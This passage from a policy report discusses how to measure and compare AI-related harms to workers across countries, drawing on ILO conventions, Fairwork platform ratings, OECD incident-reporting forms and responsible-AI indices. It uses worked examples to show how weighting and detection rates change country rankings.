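Labour standards regulate how employers and platforms behave, so a worker can lose a job to AI even when nobody has breached them. The ILO's 1982 convention on dismissal, No. 158, requires a valid reason for ending a worker's employment, and the employer's operational needs count as one. An employer who replaces a clerk with software can comply by consulting the workers' representatives, giving notice and paying what is due. In Hangzhou, Zhou won because a Chinese court found no lawful ground for the dismissal. A court elsewhere might treat the same facts as an ordinary redundancy.

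Suppose countries A and B have workforces of the same size. Employers in A replace many clerks with chatbots and follow every rule, while platforms in B close riders' accounts and ignore requests for an explanation.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks lawfully replaced by software | 40,000 | 1,000 |
| Riders refused an explanation for a closed account | 100 | 900 |
| Breaches of standards | 100 | 900 |
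| Workers who lost their job or account | 40,100 | 1,900 |

B is nine times worse than A when measured by breaches, but A is about 21 times worse than B when measured by lost work. Both comparisons are correct, and a single score would have to leave one out. Employers and many economists would say that the 40,000 redundancies are not comparable to the 900 refusals, because automation also lowers prices and creates other jobs. That is why the law allows automation. But a clerk of 58 who never finds another job has lost as much as any rider, and a count of AI harm that excluded the clerks would omit the effect most people worry about.

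A platform that never tells its riders about the software that monitors them breaches Article 13, even if no rider loses an order because of it. The breach is worth recording, since riders can't contest a system they don't know about, but researchers should not count those riders as having lost income.

Whether a harm counts as a breach also depends on whom the rules cover. The same software can rank delivery riders and warehouse pickers by speed, but a picker hired directly by an employer rather than through a platform has no rights under Convention No. 193. Other laws may fill the gap in A, but in B the picker may have only the five fundamental rights. Those would cover an injury from an impossible quota or dismissal for joining a union, but not a lower wage because the software judged the picker slow. A street vendor who loses customers to an app may lose more income than the rider or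 the picker, but nobody has breached a duty towards the vendor.

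## What would a fair cross-country scheme for AI harms look like?

No organisation yet compares AI's harms to workers across countries in a way that covers riders, warehouse pickers and street vendors alike, but several have solved part of the problem. Fairwork scores platforms in rich and poor countries by the same principles, the OECD has designed a standard form for reporting AI incidents, and a South African research centre ranks governments on responsible AI.

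### Scoring platforms

Researchers at the University of Oxford and the Berlin Social Science Centre run Fairwork with collaborators in over 39 countries, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety and health at work. They started in 2018 with platforms for local work, such as delivery, and later added online work and AI work. Fairwork's *How can we measure whether gig work is fair work?* describes workshops in Berlin, Geneva, Bangalore and Johannesburg that condensed existing standards into five principles: fair pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Each principle has a minimum standard and a more ambitious target, each worth one point, so a platform can score up to ten. A platform can earn the target point only if it meets the minimum standard. The researchers gather evidence from documents, workers and platform managers.

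Fairwork applies the same principles everywhere but sets the pay threshold locally. To earn the first pay point, a platform must pay workers in full and on time. Workers must also earn at least the local minimum wage after costs, or the wage set by a sectoral collective agreement if that is higher. Waiting time counts as working time. The second point requires a local living wage. For online work, Fairwork uses the minimum wage where the worker is located, so a client in Paris doesn't raise the threshold for a labeller in Nairobi.

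Fairwork (2019) also applies the pay principle to workers of any employment status. In an earlier example, a self-employed rider had 3.50 an hour left after petrol, and the minimum wage was 4. Convention No. 193 does not guarantee that rider the minimum wage, but a platform whose riders typically earn this little would fail Fairwork's test.

A local threshold shows whether a platform pays the local minimum wage, but it measures hardship poorly. If the minimum wage is 12 an hour in country A and 0.50 in country B, a platform that pays 11 in A fails and one that pays 0.60 in B passes. A government that froze its minimum wage for ten years would make its platforms look better. The living-wage point partly corrects this, because a living wage rises with the cost of living even when the minimum wage is frozen.

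Only four of the 16 online work platforms that Fairwork rated in 2025 could show that workers consistently earned at least the local minimum wage after costs, according to Workplace Insight's *Online gig economy is failing to meet even the most basic labour*. Fairwork awards a point only for verifiable evidence, so the other twelve may have paid less or may have lacked proof that they paid enough. Incident databases have the opposite bias, since a platform that discloses nothing has a clean record. Fairwork's rule gives platforms a reason to disclose evidence about pay.

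Scores seem to influence companies. Fairwork reports that 66 companies have agreed to 321 changes, including 56 on pay, 86 on conditions and 89 on contracts. But translating a contract into a local language counts as one change, and so does adopting a minimum wage, which costs much more. The total therefore doesn't show how much workers' incomes rose.

After Fairwork rated 12 platforms in India in 2023, companies disputed some of the ratings, and Fairwork replied that it had followed its standard method. Using the same method for every platform is a good defence against a charge of bias, but it doesn't show that the method allocates points well. Under the current rules, for example, a platform that pays a living wage a week late scores zero out of two for pay, the same as one that pays half the minimum wage. Fairwork also scores platforms' general practices, so its ratings can't be added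 up to count harmed workers.

### Recording events

The OECD's form is meant for individual events. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) started with 88 criteria from four existing sources and kept 29. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the event, who is reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, the country and the affected group are optional, so a complete report may be no use for comparing countries.

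On the form, the rider in country B can report as an affected person, choose "economic/property" as the type of harm, tick "workers", and record that the software acted without a human in the loop. Lost income therefore fits more easily here than in the OECD's definition of an incident. But the form requires supporting material, which the rider may have lost along with the account, and it has no box for employment status, usual income or insurance. The two riders' reports would therefore show that A's rider lost nearly seven times as many dollars as B's, but not that B's rider lost a larger share of income.

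*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) proposes 30 fields, with separate ones for location, affected parties and economic harm. Like the OECD form, it has no field for employment status, which is understandable in a scheme designed for telecoms and energy. Both forms can record a harm to an informal worker, but neither has a field to show that the worker was informal. The OECD form is easier to fix, because Perset and colleagues allow adopters to add mandatory criteria.

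### Scoring governments

The second edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, published in July 2026, covers 135 countries. A local expert in each country collected evidence on laws and policies, civil society and general conditions, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. Norway scored highest, with 74.66 out of 100. The overall average was about 35, and the African average was 22.

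The Index scores what governments and civil society do, so it can't record harm to any worker, formal or informal. It does help separate law from practice. Only 39 countries had a framework for protecting workers from AI, compared with 72 that had one for teaching AI skills. The experts found evidence of implementation for 55 per cent of all frameworks in force, and for 45 per cent of those in the Global South. But that evidence can be a budget or a new oversight body. Country C could set up such a body and gain points without any rider getting an account back. In February the OECD (2026) published another index, which scores countries on their AI capabilities and policies.

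The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) did not propose a way to compare harms across countries. The panel, made up of 40 scientists who advise governments without prescribing policy, concluded in July that the economic evidence is biased towards advanced economies, large firms and formal work. It wants governments to update their national statistics and AI developers to give statisticians more access. The thematic briefs it has named so far cover subjects such as the environment and child safety, but it may add others. Its next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in May 2027.

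Companies disclose little that would help such a scheme. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Closing the workforce blind spot in corporate AI governance* (2026) found that only 13 per cent of 200 major technology companies mentioned effects on workers or employment when they discussed AI.

### A design in layers

A fair scheme could combine these parts, provided it separates the things that mean the same in every country from those that don't.

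Assessors should record the facts of every event in the same way, starting from the OECD's form. They should make the date and country mandatory, accept a sworn statement when a worker has no documents, and add the fields below.

| Extra field | Why an assessor needs it |
|---|---|
| Employment status, and whether social insurance covers the worker | Shows whether the worker is informal |
| Country where the worker lives, if different | Catches losses that fall on a family abroad |
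| Usual weekly income, and weeks without it | Allows losses to be compared as a share of income |
| Insurance or other support received | Separates the platform's conduct from the state's help |
| Whether a person could and did review the decision | Distinguishes real review from a click on "confirm" |
| Evidence that software caused the harm | Guards against false attribution |

The last field matters because some employers blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. The UN panel calls exaggerated claims about AI "AI washing" and finds the problem especially acute in the current wave of layoffs. Assessors should also count each worker once, even if several categories apply. Zhou, the dismissed data worker in Hangzhou, could be labelled both "job loss" and "data work" but would add only one to the total.

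A fair scheme should judge some questions by the same minimum standard in every country. These questions would cover the ILO's five fundamental rights and the duties in Convention No. 193 to inform workers about software, explain its decisions and review them. Each question should be answered twice, once for the law and once for practice. Breaches should be reported separately, because averaging would let a country offset forced labour with good safety statistics.

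Assessors should separately score the local consequences for the worker, using the share of income lost, how many weeks the loss lasted, and how much it added to the worker's shortfall below a poverty line that rises with national living standards. Local researchers could add their own indicators, such as whether a rider had to sell their motorcycle.

WageIndicator's Labour Rights Index adjusts countries' legal scores using data on informality and the rule of law. This is better than ignoring local conditions, but it mixes them into the score. Suppose an assessor multiplied a legal score by the share of workers in formal jobs. A country with a score of 90 and 20 per cent formal employment would get 18, and so would a country with a score of 30 and 60 per cent. Yet the first country needs to bring more workers under its laws, while the second needs better laws.

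Each country should get a detection grade for the share of harms that its records contain, because without one, readers will assume that a country with few recorded harms is safe. The grade could be "good" for 20 per cent or more, "partial" for 5 to 20 per cent, and "weak" for less than 5. Researchers would estimate the share by surveying a sample of workers and checking how many of the harms they report appear in the records.

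The assessor should publish every estimate as a range, even when the range is too wide to be useful, so that funders can see where to pay for a survey.

A fair scheme would not give countries an overall rank. The panel that reviewed Doing Business in 2021 recommended dropping its ranking. International IDEA (2026), an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, publishes 30 separate indices of different aspects of democracy and deliberately produces no single score per country. It reports that its data run from 1975 to 2025, so long-term comparison doesn't depend on a total score.

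### The rider's case, with and without layers

The software closes the same kind of account in A, B and C, without a human check or a stated reason. The income figures come from the earlier example, and the detection figures are invented.

| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the platform did | Closed the account without a check or a reason | Same | Same |
| Does the law require a reason? | Yes | No | Yes |
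| Did the rider get one? | No | No | No |
| Could the rider get the decision reviewed? | Yes, by a tribunal | No | No |
| Share of income lost over six weeks | 40% | 58% | 60% |
| Daily shortfall added, as a share of the poverty line | None | 34% | 18% |
| Detection of such cases | Good (20–40%) | Weak (1–4%) | Partial (5–12%) |

Suppose an assessor wants one score per country, where 100 is the worst. The platform's conduct scores 100 in all three countries. Lost income scores 40 in A, 58 in B and 60 in C. Access to review scores 0 in A, where the rider had it, and 100 in B and C. The averages are 47 for A, 86 for B and 87 for C.

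The number makes B and C look almost identical, but their governments need to do different things. C needs officials to apply its existing law, while B has to pass one first. B's rider is also much further below the poverty line than C's. The platform seems to have treated A's rider better, although it did the same thing in all three countries. The number also leaves out how rarely anyone hears about such cases in B.

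The layers also change what an assessor can say about whole countries. Suppose software manages 10 million workers in each country. The assessor can estimate a range for the true number of cases by dividing the recorded cases by the lowest and highest plausible detection rates.

| | Recorded cases | Estimated harms | Harms per 100,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 60 | 150–300 | 1.5–3 |
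| Country B | 12 | 300–1,200 | 3–12 |
| Country C | 20 | 167–400 | 1.7–4 |

B's workers are very probably harmed more often than A's, because their ranges overlap only at 3. C's range overlaps both of the others, so we can't tell whether C is better or worse than A. A ranking would still have to place C above or below A, and readers would take that position as a finding.

### How weights decide a ranking

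Even with perfect data, a country's overall rank would depend on how the assessor combined the harms. Suppose countries A and B have these new scores, where a higher score means more harm.

| | Job loss | Surveillance | Injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| Country B | 45 | 45 | 45 |

With equal weights, A averages 40 and B averages 45, so B looks worse. If the assessor counts surveillance double, A averages (20 + 80 + 80 + 20) / 4 = 50 and B still averages 45, so A looks worse. The order switches when surveillance carries about 42 per cent of the total weight, which is between the 33 per cent it has under equal weights and the 50 per cent it has when doubled. An assessor could defend either weighting.

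The formula for combining harm scores matters as much as the weights. An arithmetic mean lets a low score on one harm fully offset a high score on another, which is reasonable when the harms share a unit. For example, an assessor can add weeks without pay after dismissals to weeks without pay after account closures, because a week without pay is much the same in both cases.

The geometric mean of three scores is the cube root of their product. Index makers like it because it penalises unevenness. The UN's Human Development Index uses it so that a country can't easily make up for poor schooling with high income. But that index scores good things, and when scores measure harm, unevenness makes a country look less harmed. A's geometric mean is the cube root of 20 × 80 × 20, which is about 32, well below its ordinary average of 40, because the two low scores pull it down. One zero would make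 the whole result zero, so a country that recorded no injuries would appear to have no AI harm.

An assessor can avoid this by first subtracting each harm score from 100 to get a protection score. A's protection scores are 80, 20 and 80, with a geometric mean of about 50.4, which converts back to a harm score of about 49.6. B's harm score stays at 45. A now looks worse than B, whereas applying the same formula directly to the harm scores makes B look worse.

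A worst-score rule uses only the highest harm score, which is 80 for A and 45 for B.

| Rule | Country A | Country B | Looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 40 | 45 | B |
| Average, surveillance doubled | 50 | 45 | A |
| Geometric mean of harm | 32 | 45 | B |
| Geometric mean of protection, converted back | 49.6 | 45 | A |
| Worst score | 80 | 45 | A |

The worst-score rule suits the floor, where one breach of a fundamental right should be enough to mark a country. It suits graded harms less well, because A's injury score could rise from 20 to 79 without changing the result. The rule also penalises countries with thin evidence. If B's true scores are all 45 but each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of the three estimates will average about 53.

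A geometric mean is useful instead for combining estimates that differ by a multiple. If one researcher puts B's harms at 300 and another at 1,200, the geometric mean is 600, which is twice the low estimate and half the high one. The ordinary average, 750, is proportionally closer to the high estimate.

Some comparisons need no weights. If another country scored 15, 70 and 10, it would have less harm than A on all three counts, and no choice of weights could reverse the ranking. A monitor can safely publish comparisons like this one, with ranges, and leave the other pairs of countries unranked.

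### Would governments ignore a dashboard?

Supporters of rankings are right that rankings attract attention, and a minister won't act on a score they never hear about. When the Global Index came out, Jordan News' *Jordan Ranks Second Regionally and 49th Globally in the Responsible AI Index* opened with the country's position. A table of layers would not have produced that headline.

But a ranking encourages governments to do whatever raises their score. *From Doing Business to B-Ready* notes that the World Bank celebrated Colombia as a successful reformer during a period of bloody repression of trade unions. The paper also warns that Ghana could undermine its progress on protecting workers if it pursued a high score in the Bank's new index. This is a trade union view, and the warning about Ghana is a prediction, but a ranking of AI harm would create an even worse incentive, because while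 detection differs as much as it does between A and B, the easiest way for a country to climb the ranking is to stop recording harms.

A monitor can regain some attention by publishing single facts. "Of 100 riders who asked why they lost their accounts, 92 got no answer" is a better headline than a rank, and the government knows what to do about it. The monitor could also name platforms, as Fairwork does, since a platform can change its software faster than a parliament can change the law. It would probably still get less coverage than a ranking, which is a real drawback but worth accepting at least until most countries reach the "good" grade for detection.

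### Would local adaptation excuse harm?

In the layered design, a government can't change the facts or the floor by arguing that its workers expect less or that account closures are normal there. That argument could affect only the scores for local consequences, which depend on measurable things such as weeks and income. If a local researcher proposes a new indicator, the monitor should approve it before anyone collects the data and publish results with and without it.

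Local legal thresholds, most clearly the minimum wage, need more care because governments control them. If a monitor reported only the share of riders who earn less than the minimum wage, a government could improve its result by cutting the minimum wage. Also reporting the share who earn less than a living wage would expose the cut, because that share would not fall.

The opposite danger is a common standard that ignores local conditions. If the monitor accepted only written contracts as proof of work, for example, most of B's workers would be missing from the data. Assessors need to look for the same harms in every country but adapt how they find evidence of them.

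### Would detection grades punish honest reporters?

If a monitor published only counts, countries that record harms honestly would look worst, as A does with 60 cases against B's 12. The grade protects A by showing that its records are more complete. It also protects a government that gets better at detecting harms. The hotline in the earlier example doubled B's recorded cases, but an estimate adjusted for better detection would not have risen.

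This works only if researchers update the detection estimate as often as the records. If they survey riders only every three years, B could look twice as harmful between surveys. Assessors should therefore mark any year in which a country changed how it collects reports, and wait to publish the trend until they have repeated the survey.

A weak grade could still embarrass a poor country that has few labour inspectors. The fair rule depends on who holds the evidence. Fairwork can withhold a point when proof is missing, because platforms have records of what they paid. If a government has no access to the platforms' logs, the monitor should give it a wide range and a grade of "weak", without adding to its harm score. If a platform refuses to share its log, the missing evidence should count against it in every country.

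Individual reporters need protection too. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and treats anonymity and whether reports go to a regulator as central design questions. In American aviation, pilots report mistakes in confidence to NASA, which can't fine them because it does not regulate airlines. Riders in B might likewise tell a riders' association about harms they would not report to a ministry.

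A monitor should use several reporting channels because each misses different workers. In *AI Incidents*, Dixon and Frase (2025) build on their earlier proposal for a hybrid system of mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. Mandatory reports could supply the platforms' logs, and citizen reports could cover home workers who have no employer to file a report.

### Who would pay, code and check?

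The Global Index shows how a small organisation can cover most of the world, but its independence could be questioned. Its main funders are Canada's International Development Research Centre and the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, and it ranks the United Kingdom seventh and Canada first in its region. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) also lists Google and Meta as research partners on other projects. Nothing suggests that these ties affected the results, but a government that scored badly could easily claim that they did.

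A monitor of AI harm should spread its funding so that no donor can do much damage by leaving. If ten donors each paid a tenth and committed for five years, the monitor could lose one after a critical report and continue. It should take no money directly from platforms, though a legal levy would be acceptable because a platform couldn't withdraw it after a bad score. The World Bank sold advice on how to score better, and the monitor should never do this. The surveys need not be expensive. At an assumed $20 per interview, surveying 400 riders in each of 50 countries would cost $400,000 a round, not counting the harder job of finding the riders.

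The ILO could host the monitor because it has the standards and the contacts with national statistical offices, but its members include the governments that the monitor would assess. A group of universities could publish what it likes but couldn't require a platform to hand over its logs. The ILO could therefore maintain the definitions and add questions about software to labour force surveys, while an independent group estimated how often harms are detected and published the results.

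Researchers in each country should do the first coding. The Global Index hired one expert per country, which gives a government only one person to pressure. Two or three local researchers would be safer, with at least one chosen by organisations of informal workers. A second coder abroad should score the platform's conduct from a file with the country's name removed. Consequences can't be scored this way, because the coder needs to know local prices and benefits. If naming the local researchers would put them at risk, the monitor should publish their evidence without their names.

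Agarwal and Nene recommend regular audits of incident databases for misreporting and misclassification. A monitor's outside auditors could recode one case in twenty and publish how often they agreed with the original coders in each country. If agreement is 90 per cent for country A and 60 per cent for country B, readers should trust comparisons within A more than comparisons between A and B.

Political pressure is hardest to resist in private, so the monitor should publish its scoring rules before it sees the year's data. It should give every government and platform the same period, say 30 days, to submit factual corrections in writing, and publish their comments and its replies in full. Staff also need someone outside management to go to when a manager asks for a different figure. At the World Bank, staff kept quiet about altered data for fear of retaliation. Anyone should be able to download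 the anonymised cases and the code and reproduce the tables, so that outsiders can detect a figure that doesn't match the evidence.
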